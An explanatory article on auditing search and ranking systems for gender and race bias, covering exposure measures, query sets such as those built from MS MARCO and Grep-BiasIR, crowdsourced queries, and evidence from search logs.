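# Auditing search and retrieval systems for bias with crowdsourced queries and rank-based measures

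## What a bias audit of search results measures

A bias audit of a search system tests whether its results favour one social group over another when the searcher hasn't asked for that. The auditor sends the system queries that don't mention any group, records which documents it returns and in what order, and measures how often and how high in the ranking each group appears. The characteristic being audited, such as gender or race, is called the protected attribute. These audits developed from information retrieval, the branch of computer science that builds and evaluates search engines, and use most of its vocabulary and some of its mathematics.

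### Queries, documents and rankers

A query is the text a person types into the search box. A document is whatever unit the system returns, such as a web page, a news article, a single paragraph or a job applicant's CV. The collection is all the documents the system can search. In *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020) define text ranking as returning a ranked list of texts from the collection that does as well as possible on some measure of quality. The measure usually rests on relevance judgements, which are human assessors' labels for whether a document answers a query. These labels are opinions, and Lin and colleagues give 60 percent as a commonly cited figure for the overlap between two assessors. A bias audit can do without relevance judgements because it measures how groups are represented in the results, not how well the results answer the query.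 The judgements matter if someone objects that documents about men ranked higher because they answered the query better.

Much of the research on bias in text ranking uses MS MARCO, a public collection of about 8.8 million passages with real queries from Microsoft's search engine Bing. *MS MARCO* (2016) reports that human editors saw the ten passages Bing had ranked highest for a question and marked the ones they used to write an answer. The collection has over 500,000 training queries but only about one passage labelled relevant for each, so an auditor who finds a passage about men ranked above a seemingly equal passage about women will seldom have a label for both. *The tale of two MS MARCO* (2023) points out that every passage is there because Bing connected it to one of about a million queries, so an audit on MS MARCO tests rankers on text that a commercial search engine had already selected.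 The passages are also short, averaging 56 words, so a single pronoun can decide which group a passage counts towards.

A ranker is a model that orders documents by their estimated relevance to a query. BM25, the standard word-matching formula, adds up a score for each query word in the document, giving rare words more weight and correcting for document length. A bi-encoder is a neural network that turns the query and the document separately into vectors (lists of numbers) and compares the two. The system can compute the document vectors in advance, which keeps searching fast. A cross-encoder processes the query and the document together as one text. This captures how their words relate, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that it requires a full run of the network for every pair. Many cross-encoders build on BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018.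 A language-model re-ranker prompts a large language model to order the documents. According to *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025), the model may score one document at a time, pick the more relevant of two, or write out the whole order at once.

Large search systems nearly always combine a fast ranker with a slow one. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which BM25 or a bi-encoder scans the whole collection and picks several hundred or several thousand candidates, and a more powerful model re-ranks only those. This matters for an audit because if the candidates for a query include only ten passages that mention women, the re-ranker cannot show an eleventh, even if it scores passages fairly.

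### Why position counts

Two rankings of the same documents can treat groups very differently, because people look mostly at the top results. Eye-tracking studies cited by Lin and colleagues show that users scan results from the top down and become more likely to give up as they go. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people click on results because of their placement rather than their relevance, and that the mix of results influences what they believe after a search.

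Researchers call the first of these effects position bias. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) defines it, for a given rank, as the fraction of users who examine the item there. The operator of a search engine can measure that fraction by eye-tracking, or estimate it by swapping results and observing what changes. An outside auditor generally has to assume a curve instead, and the usual choice is the position weight

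$$w(i) = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

where *i* is the rank. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, took this formula from discounted cumulative gain, a standard measure of search quality that gives less credit to relevant documents further down. The top result has a weight of 1, the second 0.63 and the tenth 0.29, so the step from first to second place costs slightly more than the eight steps after it. The sum of the position weights of a group's documents is that group's exposure.

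The discount curve is a convention, and others exist. Lin and colleagues call it a reasonably accurate, though simplified, model of what users do. Because the curve never reaches zero, an audit needs a cut-off, the number of top results it counts. A cut-off of ten corresponds to the first page of most desktop search engines.

### Being described and being ranked

Representation bias is the disproportionate presence of one social group among the people whom retrieved documents are about. It can harm readers who assume the results reflect the world, as well as the group that the results leave out. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) gives the example of an image search for "CEO" that returns almost only men. Someone who treats those images as a sample of chief executives gets a wrong idea of who holds the job.

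Unfair allocation concerns how a system distributes the opportunities that come with a high rank among the people or documents it ranks. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance places all the men above the women. The men's average relevance is only 0.03 higher, but under the logarithmic position weight the women receive about 45 percent less exposure (the paper gives 30 percent, which does not match its formula). An employer who interviews from the top will meet few of the women.

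Audits of representation and audits of allocation calculate exposure in the same way, but they take group labels from different places. An article by a woman about male executives counts as male in an audit of representation and as female in an audit of allocation between authors. The two kinds of audit also treat merit differently. An applicant's qualifications are part of whether her rank is fair, whereas a passage on becoming a chief executive is no better an answer for saying "he". Most audits of text ranking measure representation, but the two problems are not fully separate. Rekabsaz and colleagues argue that skewed content can also lead to an unfair distribution of opportunities and resources.

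A skew in either case is not unfair by itself. Fang, Singh and Tao (2024), in *Fairness in Search Systems*, use "bias" for an observable property of a system and "fairness" for the ethical judgement about it. A restaurant search that favours nearby places is biased, but nobody objects to it. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, make the same point about gender. Documents about women should come first for "ovarian cancer", but for "salary negotiation tips" a change from male to female wording should not affect the ranking. Auditors therefore use bias-sensitive queries, which name no group but for which people judge skewed results to be socially harmful. For such queries, Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Grep-BiasIR*, expect a fair system to represent the groups in balance or not at all. Auditors thus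 make much of the ethical judgement when they choose the queries, before they measure anything.

### The audit in five steps

Grep-BiasIR, a dataset for studying gender bias in search, includes the query "how to become ceo". Suppose a ranker returns these five documents first (the order is invented for illustration).

| Rank | Whom the document mentions | Gendered words | Position weight |
|---|---|---|---|
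| 1 | men only | 3 | 1.00 |
| 2 | neutral | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | men only | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | women only | 2 | 0.43 |
| 5 | neutral | 0 | 0.39 |

A neutral document either mentions no group, as in both cases here, or represents the groups in balance. To get from a list like this to a finding, an auditor takes five steps and must make a choice at each one. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020) took all five on MS MARCO in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, so their study is a convenient model.

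1. Collect queries. These must name no group, because a search for an ancient king returns text about men for reasons that have nothing to do with the ranker. Rekabsaz and Schedl used 1,765 queries that human annotators had labelled as free of gender. The auditor has to choose where the queries come from (a search engine's log, the researchers themselves, paid crowd workers) and who decides that a skew would do harm. "How to become ceo" is an easy case. "Hair loss treatment", also in Grep-BiasIR, is harder, since men and women may well need different answers.

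2. Run the ranker. Here the choice lies between a live search engine and a fixed collection. A live engine shows what users actually get, but an outsider cannot tell whether a skew comes from the ranker or from the pages available to it. With a fixed collection the auditor can give several rankers the same texts and attribute the differences between their lists to the rankers. Rekabsaz and Schedl compared BM25 with six neural rankers in this way, and their BERT models re-ranked the top 200 passages from BM25.

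3. Assign documents to groups. The common method for text is a list of words that signal each group. Rekabsaz and Schedl used 32 words per gender, among them "she" and "woman", "he" and "man". The auditor must decide whether one such word settles the matter or whether the number of words counts. In the example, the documents at ranks 1 and 3 are equally male under a yes-or-no rule; under a count, the top document is more male. A document that mentions both men and women needs a rule of its own.

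4. Turn positions into a score. This takes a position weight, or a decision to ignore order within the top results, and a cut-off. The cut-off can matter a good deal: at three, the only document about women drops out of the example altogether. The auditor also has to settle whether neutral documents count as evidence of fairness or simply do not count, and how to combine queries. In a plain average of signed scores, a male skew on one query and a female skew on another cancel out, and the system looks balanced although neither list was.

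5. Compare the score with a baseline. A score means little until the auditor says what a fair result would have been. One option is a target distribution, the group shares that the audit treats as fair; *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* (2020) describes comparing each group's exposure with such a target. For "how to become ceo" the target might be equal shares, or women's actual share of chief executives, and one and the same list can fall short of the former while exceeding the latter. Other baselines are a random ordering of the same documents and the results of another ranker.

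Rekabsaz and Schedl took the last approach. Every ranker they tested leaned towards men, and the neural models generally leaned further than BM25. They acknowledged that their scores do not account for how unevenly men and women appear in the collection. Rankers can still be compared on the same texts, but the size of any one ranker's score reflects both the ranker and the collection. Rekabsaz and colleagues later gave an extreme example: if every document containing the word "nurse" described a woman, every ranker would return a skewed list for that word.

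### Two genders, and little on race

Most text-ranking audits treat gender as binary, as is common across the field. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) reviewed papers on search and recommendation from 2017 to 2021 and found 73 that used a gender variable. Of these, 62 treated gender as binary without comment, and none offered a category that affirmed non-binary identities. Researchers who audit text ranking often acknowledge the limitation. Krieg and colleagues call their two-gender design a pragmatic choice and attribute it partly to a lack of English vocabulary for other genders.

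The choice of gender categories affects what an audit can detect. Grep-BiasIR uses "their" and "them" as neutral words, so a passage about a non-binary person who goes by "they" would look like one that mentions no gender. A score that subtracts women's presence from men's leaves out everyone else. Pinney and colleagues advise against methods limited to two categories, even when the data have only two. The framework of Rekabsaz and colleagues can handle any number of groups, with an expected share for each, but they too ran it with only two. Seyedsalehi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Systems*, argue that a binary fails to cover human variation in sex, let alone gender.

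There is less work on race. Rekabsaz and colleagues say their framework could also handle race and ethnicity, but the query sets they published with it concern gender. Chen and colleagues traced how gendered words change the scores of bi-encoders, but they leave open whether race or age works through similar pathways. Race is probably studied less partly because English pronouns mark gender in most texts about a particular person, while few everyday words mark race. A word list that works tolerably for gender would therefore miss most documents about, say, Black chief executives.

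## Choosing gender-neutral queries with human annotators

An auditor who wants queries that don't name a gender can filter real searches or ask experts to write new ones. Rekabsaz and Schedl filtered Bing searches from MS MARCO for their 2020 audit, and later researchers have used the labels from that audit to build several other query sets.

### Labelling real searches

MS MARCO has tens of thousands of test queries, so Rekabsaz and Schedl made a shortlist for human annotators. They ran the queries through the seven rankers they meant to compare, BM25 and six neural models, and scored each query's top ten passages by how much more often male words occurred than female words. For each ranker, they took the 500 queries with the most male-leaning results and the 500 with the most female-leaning results. This gave 7,000 entries, but many queries appeared more than once, which left 3,924 different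 ones. Retrieval researchers call this method pooling and have used it since the 1970s, mostly to decide which documents human assessors should judge.

Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, then put each query into one of four categories.

| Category | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-gendered | 1,765 | "what is a synonym for beautiful" |
| Female | 742 | "earliest pregnancy symptoms" |
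| Male | 1,202 | "who was the king of ancient rome" |
| Other or multiple genders | 41 | "how long was shakespeare married to anne" |

A query counted as gendered if it contained a gendered word such as "king", a word that implies a gender, such as "pregnant", or the name of a person, such as Nelson Mandela. Three workers categorized each query, and the majority choice determined its category. The auditors dropped the 174 queries for which each worker chose a different category, which left 3,750, and used only the 1,765 non-gendered ones in the audit.

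Majority votes can still mislabel queries. One query in the "other or multiple" category is "is g dragon gay", although the rapper G-Dragon is a man and the question is about his sexual orientation. A subtler problem is that "non-gendered" describes only the wording of a query. The non-gendered query "what is the meaning of resurrect" names nobody, but passages that explain the word are likely to mention Jesus and so use "he", a male lean that is hardly a social harm.

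### The effect of choosing queries by their bias scores

A query entered the pool because at least one ranker had returned strongly gendered passages for it, and the audit then measured how gendered the passages were. Its scores therefore can't show how far the results of an ordinary search lean. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe a classifier, built by Amin Bigdeli, that was trained to reproduce the workers' labels and then applied to 51,827 MS MARCO queries. It labelled 93 percent of them neutral, against 47 percent in the pool, which shows how unusual the pool is. The 1,765 queries in the audit are therefore less than 4 percent of the neutral queries available, and they are the ones with the most extreme results. When Rekabsaz and colleagues later tested rankers on 30 queries from another benchmark that had not been shortlisted by bias, the fairness scores were already close to the maximum.

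The pool also fixes the balance between male and female leans, because each ranker contributed 500 queries from each end, whatever the proportions in everyday searching. If male-leaning results were three times as common as female-leaning ones, the shortlist would not reflect it. The annotators then removed more male queries than female ones, which shifted the balance again. The finding that every ranker leaned towards men therefore holds for these queries, but in a random sample of searches the lean could differ in size, and conceivably in direction.

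The selection affects comparisons between rankers less. All seven searched the same passages for the same queries and contributed the same number of entries to the pool, so the selection did not single out any of them. The neural models' results were generally more gender-skewed than BM25's, which is reasonable evidence about queries for which some ranker returns strongly gendered text. The gap may be much smaller on ordinary queries.

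Rankers that were not used to choose the queries have an easier test, because the queries were not selected to include those on which they do worst. Rekabsaz and colleagues, for example, compared BM25 and three older kinds of neural model, all used to choose the queries, with two small BERT rankers that were not. The advantage is probably modest, since the neural models re-rank passages that BM25 has found, so the rankers' most extreme queries must overlap considerably.

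The same doubt affects one of the 2020 results. Rekabsaz and Schedl trained two versions of four of their neural models, one starting from word vectors learned on other text and the other from random numbers. The version with pre-trained vectors was usually more biased. But the pool used 14 lists from seven models, so it included only one version of each model. If that was the pre-trained version, some of the difference may come from the selection.

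A random sample of neutral queries would avoid these problems, but it would have to be larger to detect the same difference between two rankers. Rekabsaz and colleagues found no appreciable gendered content in about 79 percent of the query-passage pairs in MS MARCO's training data, so random queries would often add little to a measurement of gender bias.

### Asking whether a skew would do harm

In 2021 Rekabsaz and colleagues filtered the 1,765 queries a second time. Two postdoctoral researchers, both experts on bias, judged each query separately. They first answered the same question as the crowd workers, whether the query was gender-neutral. Then they judged whether gender bias in its results would be "socially problematic", meaning that it could reinforce existing gender norms and so promote inequality. To narrow the second question, they used a list of areas with recognised gender equality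 problems: education, career, health, violence and exploitation, social inequality, and politics.

Only queries that both researchers accepted on both counts were kept, which left 215, about one in eight. The 30 queries mentioned above went through the same two filters. They come from the 2019 Deep Learning Track of TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations for search systems.

The researchers published their reasoning along with the queries. "How important is a governor?" is listed under career and politics, because biased results would reinforce stereotypes about career choices. Biased results for "when do babies start eating whole foods" would support the norm that women look after children, which might affect women's careers. "How do i figure my normal bmi" is listed under health. Results that lean towards women would suggest that weight matters more for women, and might encourage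 men to live unhealthily.

The argument about the governor is short and easy to accept, but the one about body mass index takes several steps, and a sceptic could dispute each of them. With enough steps, nearly any query about daily life can be connected to one of the six domains, though the two researchers kept so few queries that they evidently did not go that far. Some of the reasons also assume that bias runs in one direction. The one for body mass index describes a lean towards women but includes no harm from a lean towards men. A score based only on balance penalises both equally. That is consistent if balance is the ideal, but the published reason then justifies only one of the two penalties.

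### Grep-BiasIR: queries written by experts

A member of Krieg and colleagues' team wrote the queries for Grep-BiasIR instead of taking them from a search log. Each is two to nine words long, and they were written to fit seven categories based on earlier research into gender roles.

| Category | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 14 | "what is considered plus size" |
| Child care | 14 | "how to make newborn smile" |
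| Cognitive capabilities | 12 | "most important scientists in the world" |
| Domestic work | 15 | "tired of washing dishes" |
| Career | 20 | "how to ask for pay rise" |
| Physical capabilities | 19 | "best athletes of all time" |
| Sex and relationship | 23 | "signs of cheating in a relationship" |

Krieg and colleagues give the total as 118, but these counts add up to 117. Their printed list also contains "how to become ceo" and "what defines a bad parent" twice each. An auditor who averages over the set should check for duplicates first.

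Each query comes with two documents, each made up of a title and a short text. One document answers the query and comes from its Google results. The other doesn't answer it and comes either from the same results or from the authors. Every document has a female, a male and a neutral version, which makes six per query and 708 in all. The three versions are matched documents, meaning that they differ only in the words that indicate a group. For "how to become ceo", the title of the relevant document is about what enables "some men", "some women" or "some people" to become CEOs, depending on the version.

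Two postdoctoral reviewers graded every query and document as high, medium or low in quality, and only those graded high went into the dataset. The reviewers also looked for hidden signs of gender. For example, the neutral document on important scientists originally listed Sara Josephine Baker, Ben Barres and Lauren Esposito, but now gives only their surnames.

The reviewers also labelled the stereotype people would expect for each query as towards women, towards men, or unspecified. For example, "How to easily clean at home" is labelled "female". A direction counted only if both reviewers chose it. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) reports totals of 120 towards women and 54 towards men. Each query has six documents, so these are probably counts of documents, equivalent to 20 and 9 queries. If so, the reviewers agreed on a direction for only about a quarter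 of the queries, even though the set was written around gender stereotypes.

No ranker's scores influenced the choice of these queries, so old and new rankers can be compared on the same set. But nobody knows how often people search for "household chores for agility", one of the entries under domestic work. Krieg and colleagues acknowledge other limits: the set is small and covers only two genders, the writer and both reviewers are women with a Western background, and some of the stereotypes are old-fashioned, such as the assumption that couples are heterosexual.

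Chen and colleagues found another problem when they traced how rankers score the matched documents. Some queries contain the same neutral word as the neutral document, such as "partner" in a query about partners who are too tall. The neutral version then matches the query more closely than the male or female version, and a ranker that scores documents on matching words will place it higher for reasons unrelated to gender. People who write queries for matched documents therefore need to leave such words out.

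### Who decides, and how far annotators agree

Crowd workers decided only whether a query mentioned gender. Two researchers decided whether a skew would matter in 2021, and the writer and two reviewers did so for Grep-BiasIR. Navid Rekabsaz and Markus Schedl co-authored all these sets, and the query "when do babies start eating whole foods" is in both the 215 and Grep-BiasIR. Results that agree across these sets are therefore weaker confirmation than results that agree across independently made sets.

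Seyedsalehi and colleagues warn that annotators' identities and experiences shape their labels, and that annotation can reflect prevailing norms. Experts have an advantage because they can give reasons that others can examine. Rekabsaz and colleagues call their 215 queries an initial set and invite other researchers to extend the domains it covers. A panel of search engine users might still divide the queries differently.

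Users' behaviour is some evidence of what they want, but not of what does harm. Seyedsalehi and colleagues report that a 2023 study of Bing's logs by Raj and others found about 4.7 million cases of people repeating a search with a gender added, such as "NCAA scores" followed by "NCAA women's scores". An auditor could use such logs to find the neutral queries people enter when they have one gender in mind.

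Neither the 2020 nor the 2021 paper reports a standard chance-corrected measure of agreement between annotators, such as kappa. In 2020, the three workers each chose a different category for 4.4 percent of queries. If they had chosen at random, in the proportions of the final categories, this would have happened for about 20 percent. They clearly weren't guessing, but we can't tell from this figure how many of the other labels had only two of the three votes. Agreement is even harder to judge for the second filter, because the two experts may have disagreed about a query that failed or both considered it harmless. Mousavian and colleagues report a moderate kappa of 0.575, but for crowd workers who judged the gender bias of passages. Whether a skew would be socially harmful is a harder question, and agreement on it could well be lower.

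### Query sets of 2025 and 2026

Recent gender audits mostly reuse the older query sets. Mousavian and colleagues tested four rankers on Grep-BiasIR and on 20 random queries from each of the 1,765-query and 215-query sets. By their main measure, the cross-encoder MiniLM was the fairest on Grep-BiasIR, and a large BERT model was the fairest on the sample from the 215-query set. On the sample from the 1,765-query set, the fairest ranker depended on how much credit the measure gave to neutral documents. The samples are small and the margins narrow, so some of this variation may be due to chance, but it is still a good reason not to call a ranker the fairest based on one query set.

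The 2020 labels have also been used to train classifiers that replace the annotators. Le, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2026), in *Refairmulate*, used one to select neutral MS MARCO queries, then generated rewordings meant to retrieve less biased results. The dataset contains up to 321,604 pairs of an original query and a rewording. They argue that because only neutral queries remain, any bias in the results comes from the system and not from the query. This claim is too strong, because the classifier reached at most 86 percent accuracy on the workers' labels. A gendered query misclassified as neutral will retrieve text about its own gender, which will be wrongly measured as bias in the ranker. Le and colleagues also selected the rewordings by their measured bias. The rewordings in their best subset have an average bias of zero because only pairs that reached zero were included.

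None of these sets covers race. Pooling would be hard to repeat for race because it relies on word lists, which work poorly there. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* (2026) draws on another source, the topics of TREC's 2022 Fair Ranking Track, which are lists of keywords ("Sailing, ocean, sailboat, paddle"). A language model turned these into natural queries. The audit breaks its results down by eight attributes, including gender, age, occupation and geography, but not race.

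Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a query set for race in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*. They note that earlier studies mostly used neutral queries, whereas real queries often carry signs of who is asking. They took 4,999 health questions in what they call White Mainstream English and automatically added features of African American Language, three times for each question. They also collected 656 real questions that a classifier had linked to African American Language. All six rankers they tested placed the right answer lower, on average, for the questions with those features.

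These queries test whether a ranker serves some searchers worse, but not whom the results are about. Because their wording signals a group, they aren't bias-sensitive queries in the usual sense. The rewritten questions keep the content the same, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the phrasing is artificial. In the real questions, "she", "her", "periods" and "baby" were among the words that set the African American Language questions apart, so the two groups of questions also differed in which patients they were about.

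## Search queries written by crowd workers

An auditor can pay ordinary people to write queries instead of filtering a search log or asking experts. Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues (2023), in *Show me a "Male Nurse"!*, collected more than 3,000 queries from 400 people in the UK. They wanted to know whether people put gender stereotypes into their queries, not to audit a search engine. Four of the six authors later reused the data to test rankers, so the details of the experiment matter for that audit too.

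### Writing a query for a known document

In the experiment, participants saw a document (a title and a short text) and wrote a query that would bring it to the top of the search results. The documents came from Grep-BiasIR, in which Krieg and colleagues provide matched female, male and neutral versions. One was about extended parental leave for moms, dads or parents, depending on the version.

The researchers then checked each query for gendered words, including pronouns, names and words like "actress". For the version about dads, "childcare for working dads" named a gender and "childcare parental leave" did not. The researchers included the neutral versions mainly to hide the study's purpose. Fewer than 2 percent of the queries written for them named a gender.

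The design draws on prototype theory, which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s. It holds that people organise a category around its most typical member. They tend to mention a feature only when it departs from that member, so they say "green banana" but rarely "yellow banana". Someone who pictures a typical nurse as a woman will likewise say "male nurse" for a man but just "nurse" for a woman. Kopeinik and colleagues therefore expected people to name the gender more often when a document went against the stereotype of its topic. Their measure of this is the mention gap:

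$$\text{mention gap} = \frac{N_c}{Q_c} - \frac{N_s}{Q_s}$$

Here *Q_c* is the number of queries written for counter-stereotypical documents, such as the one about dads on parental leave, and *N_c* is how many of those queries name a gender. *Q_s* and *N_s* are the same counts for stereotypical documents. The gap runs from −1 to 1. It is zero when people name the gender equally often in both cases, even if they always or never name it. Copying words from the title should raise both shares about equally, so it has little effect on the gap.

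### What the pilot and the main study found

In the pilot, workers in the United States wrote queries of up to four words on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 423 workers, 224 remained after data cleaning. Kopeinik, Mara and colleagues list 22 pilot documents in their *Supplementary Material*, seven of which they left out of the analysis. Workers could do as many tasks as they liked, and the number of queries each wrote ranged from one to 63.

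The main study fixed this by giving all 400 participants the same eight documents, each in a randomly chosen version. The participants came from Prolific, a recruitment site for research studies. The results below are for the 214 people in the control group, who read only a neutral text about search technology beforehand.

| Study and documents | Named gender, counter-stereotypical | Named gender, stereotypical | Mention gap |
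|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, all 15 documents | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Main study, all 8 documents | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Main study, female stereotype | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Main study, male stereotype | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The gap more than doubled between the two studies, but the researchers had picked the eight documents because they showed the largest differences in the pilot. If the seven they dropped had an average gap of zero, the eight they kept would already have averaged about 0.36 in the pilot (assuming equal numbers of queries per document). The country, the recruitment site and some of the wording also changed. Because the 0.43 gap comes from new participants, it is good evidence that people name gender unevenly for these eight documents, but it is probably too high for gender-stereotyped topics in general.

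Kopeinik and colleagues call the effect medium-sized, with a φ of 0.33 (φ measures the association between two yes-or-no variables). That number matches the gap between the two shares divided by their sum, a calculation that leaves out queries that name no gender. φ would be about 0.45 if calculated from all the queries.

It is less clear that the gap measures stereotyping. A father who wants advice for fathers may have learned that a plain search on parental leave returns pages for mothers, so he adds "dads" to get better results. Kopeinik and colleagues raise this possibility, but they point out that people who were less confident in their search skills named counter-stereotypical genders slightly more often. However, the correlation was only −0.145, relied on self-assessment, and was one of 18 that they tested. The paper also reports a weak influence of conservative views. Conservative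 participants named the gender more often for stereotypical documents, which would narrow the gap, but their gap did not differ significantly from other people's.

A difference between men and women fits prototype theory better. For documents with a male stereotype, men specified the male gender in 28 percent of cases, while women did so in 48 percent. Men apparently saw less need to specify that a chief executive was a man.

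### The educational text

The other 186 participants first read a text on how search results can reflect social stereotypes. The text had no overall effect; the average gap per participant was 0.43 in both groups.

The researchers also looked at men and women separately. Among men, the text reduced the gap by 0.11, although the 95 percent confidence interval (−0.23 to 0.01) just includes zero. Among women, it increased the gap by 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25). Nearly all of the change came from stereotypical documents. Men who had read the text named the gender more often than those who had not (49 versus 39 percent), while women who had read it named the gender less often (36 versus 45 percent).

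Kopeinik and colleagues don't know why this happened. Some women may have taken the text as advice to leave gender out and left it out where they needed it least. That would be a reasonable response to a warning about gender bias, but it would increase the bias measured by the mention gap. The researchers looked for this pattern only after finding no overall effect, so it needs to be confirmed in a new study.

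### From the experiment to 280 audit queries

*Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison* (Ratz, Schedl and colleagues, 2024) built an audit set from the data by taking 280 queries that don't mention gender, 35 on each of eight topics, and adding two gendered variants of each, one that fits the stereotype and one that goes against it. For "becoming a CEO", the variants might be "becoming a male CEO" and "becoming a female CEO". The audit compares the results for each neutral query with the results for its variants.

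The neutral queries keep the variety of the participants' own wording. Queries about chief executives included both "what makes a good CEO" and "skills needed to be a ceo", while an expert writing one query per topic would have had to choose one. The gendered variants are less natural because the researchers wrote them. Participants who had a gender in mind often changed the whole phrase, for example to "paternity leave" or "female career success".

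The set is also less informative than its size suggests. If one query about parental leave returns mostly passages about mothers, the other 34 probably do too. Statisticians call this clustering and correct for it with the design effect:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of queries per topic, and *ρ* is the correlation between the bias scores of two queries on the same topic. If we assume *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 34 × 0.1 = 4.4. Dividing 280 by 4.4 gives about 64, so the set carries as much information about the average bias as 64 independent queries. The margin of error is about twice what we would calculate if we ignored the topics.

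| Assumed correlation within topics | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.34 | 209 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 11.2 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 16 |

The true correlation depends on the ranker and the bias measure, and an auditor can estimate it from the scores. It could easily be higher than 0.1, because "how to be a ceo" and "becoming a CEO" are likely to retrieve many of the same passages. Adding queries on the same topics would hardly help, since at a correlation of 0.1 even an unlimited number would be only as informative as 80 independent queries. By comparison, 280 queries, each on an unrelated topic, would be as informative as 280 independent ones. The 215 queries that two experts selected from MS MARCO cover many more subjects, so this smaller set may well be more informative.

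Comparisons between two rankers may be less affected by topic, because the auditor can take the difference between their scores for each query, which removes any lean that the topic gives both. A cautious auditor would still average the differences within each topic and base the margin of error on the eight averages. Even then, the result applies only to these eight topics, which researchers picked for their large effects on people.

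### How rewording a query changes measured bias

Having 35 wordings per topic makes each topic's score depend less on chance phrasing. Ratz and colleagues found that measures based on gendered words in the results are highly sensitive to how a query is worded. An audit with one query per topic could reach a different conclusion with slightly different phrasing.

In the largest subset of Refairmulate, a 2026 dataset of reworded MS MARCO queries, the average bias score fell from 0.058 to 0.009 with rewording. Much of that drop was inevitable because Le and colleagues selected the rewordings partly for their low scores.

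A comparison with an older dataset partly avoids this problem. Rewordings in the older set were chosen for relevance alone, and 76,289 of its queries are also in Refairmulate. For these queries, the average bias score was 0.180 for the original wording, 0.097 for the rewordings chosen for relevance, and 0.031 for those from Refairmulate. Bias therefore fell by almost half even when rewordings were not chosen to reduce it. However, the shared queries were originally about three times as biased as the average for Refairmulate's largest subset, and a query with an unusually high score will tend to score lower under almost any rewording.

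Le and colleagues also trained a model to choose among rewordings and tested it on the two query sets from the 2020 and 2021 audits. Bias fell by 60 percent on the 1,765 queries and by 79 percent on the 215. Both sets have the same weakness, since they come from a pool that Rekabsaz and Schedl selected for extreme scores. A test with other rankers is more convincing, because rewordings that Le and colleagues had selected with BM25 also reduced bias with four neural rankers, by up to 48.5 percent.

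Some rewordings change the question, even though Le and colleagues used a model to remove those that had drifted in meaning. "Mig 29 fighter vs f16" is a request for a comparison, while its replacement is about what the two planes were intended to do. Other rewordings barely change the question, but the score can still shift. Replacing "what size nappies does a 6 month old wear" with "what size nappies should kids be in at 6 months" reduced the bias score by 78 percent. Wording affects the measurement, though the averages probably overstate its effect when the meaning stays the same. Auditors would benefit from testing several wordings per topic and reporting how far the scores vary.

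### What prompted queries miss

Crowd workers in the experiment knew the answer before they wrote the query, whereas real searchers usually don't and may not know the right vocabulary either. Someone who has just read a text about "extended parental leave" is likely to reuse those words, so prompted queries probably suit BM25 and other word-matching rankers better than real queries do.

The workers also weren't searching for information they needed themselves. They wrote one query for a document that somebody else had chosen and never saw any results. A real searcher might notice that the first page of results is about the wrong people and try again. The 280 queries give each topic the same weight, although some topics may come up far more often than others in actual searches.

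With crowdsourced queries, the researchers know what each query was for. In a search log, two people may type the same words and want different things, and men and women may differ in what they search for, so an auditor who finds a difference has to work out whether it comes from the search engine or from its users.

### Search logs

In *Patterns of gender-specializing query reformulation*, Raj, Craswell and colleagues (2023) studied 4.7 million cases from Bing's 2021 logs in which a user repeated a search with a gender added. Users added a term for women in 54 percent of these cases and a term for men in 46 percent. The median time between the two queries was 19 seconds.

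| Topic of the first query | Rate compared with all topics | Share adding a term for women |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping and fashion | 15.7 | 50% |
| Health | 2.0 | 52% |
| Sports and outdoors | 2.0 | 62% |
| Parenting | 1.7 | 41% |
| History | 0.6 | 82% |
| Politics | 0.3 | 70% |
| Education | 0.3 | 67% |
| Finance | 0.2 | 57% |

The rate accounts for how common each topic is on Bing. It is highest for shopping and fashion, where most people simply want things that fit them, and low for education, politics and finance, where a skew is more likely to cause social harm. An auditor who drew queries from this sample without balancing the topics would get many queries about shopping and fashion.

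Some people added a gender to their query because the first results had too little about it. The results for "NCAA basketball score" were mostly about men's teams, and many users followed up with "NCAA women's basketball score". Others added "men's", perhaps to filter out the few results about women. For "hiking boots", the web pages suited everyone, but most of the images were aimed at men. When users clicked on a result after rewording their query, 62 percent of the time that result had not been on the original page.

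Raj and colleagues also tested an idea close to prototype theory, that people name a gender mainly when it departs from the default. If so, people should add "male" to queries associated with women and "female" to queries associated with men. The researchers measured these associations with word vectors and found a slight overall tendency in this direction. But within individual topics the correlations were weak (between −0.2 and 0.2), and for literature, sports and shopping they were the opposite of what the idea predicts. Users often added the gender that a query such as "baby doll dress" already suggested.

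The strong effect in the experiment therefore doesn't carry over directly to everyday searching. The experiment and the log results don't clearly contradict each other, though, because the log sample leaves out everyone who named a gender in their first query. The experiment also assigned people documents that went against stereotypes, and people may seldom look for such documents on their own.

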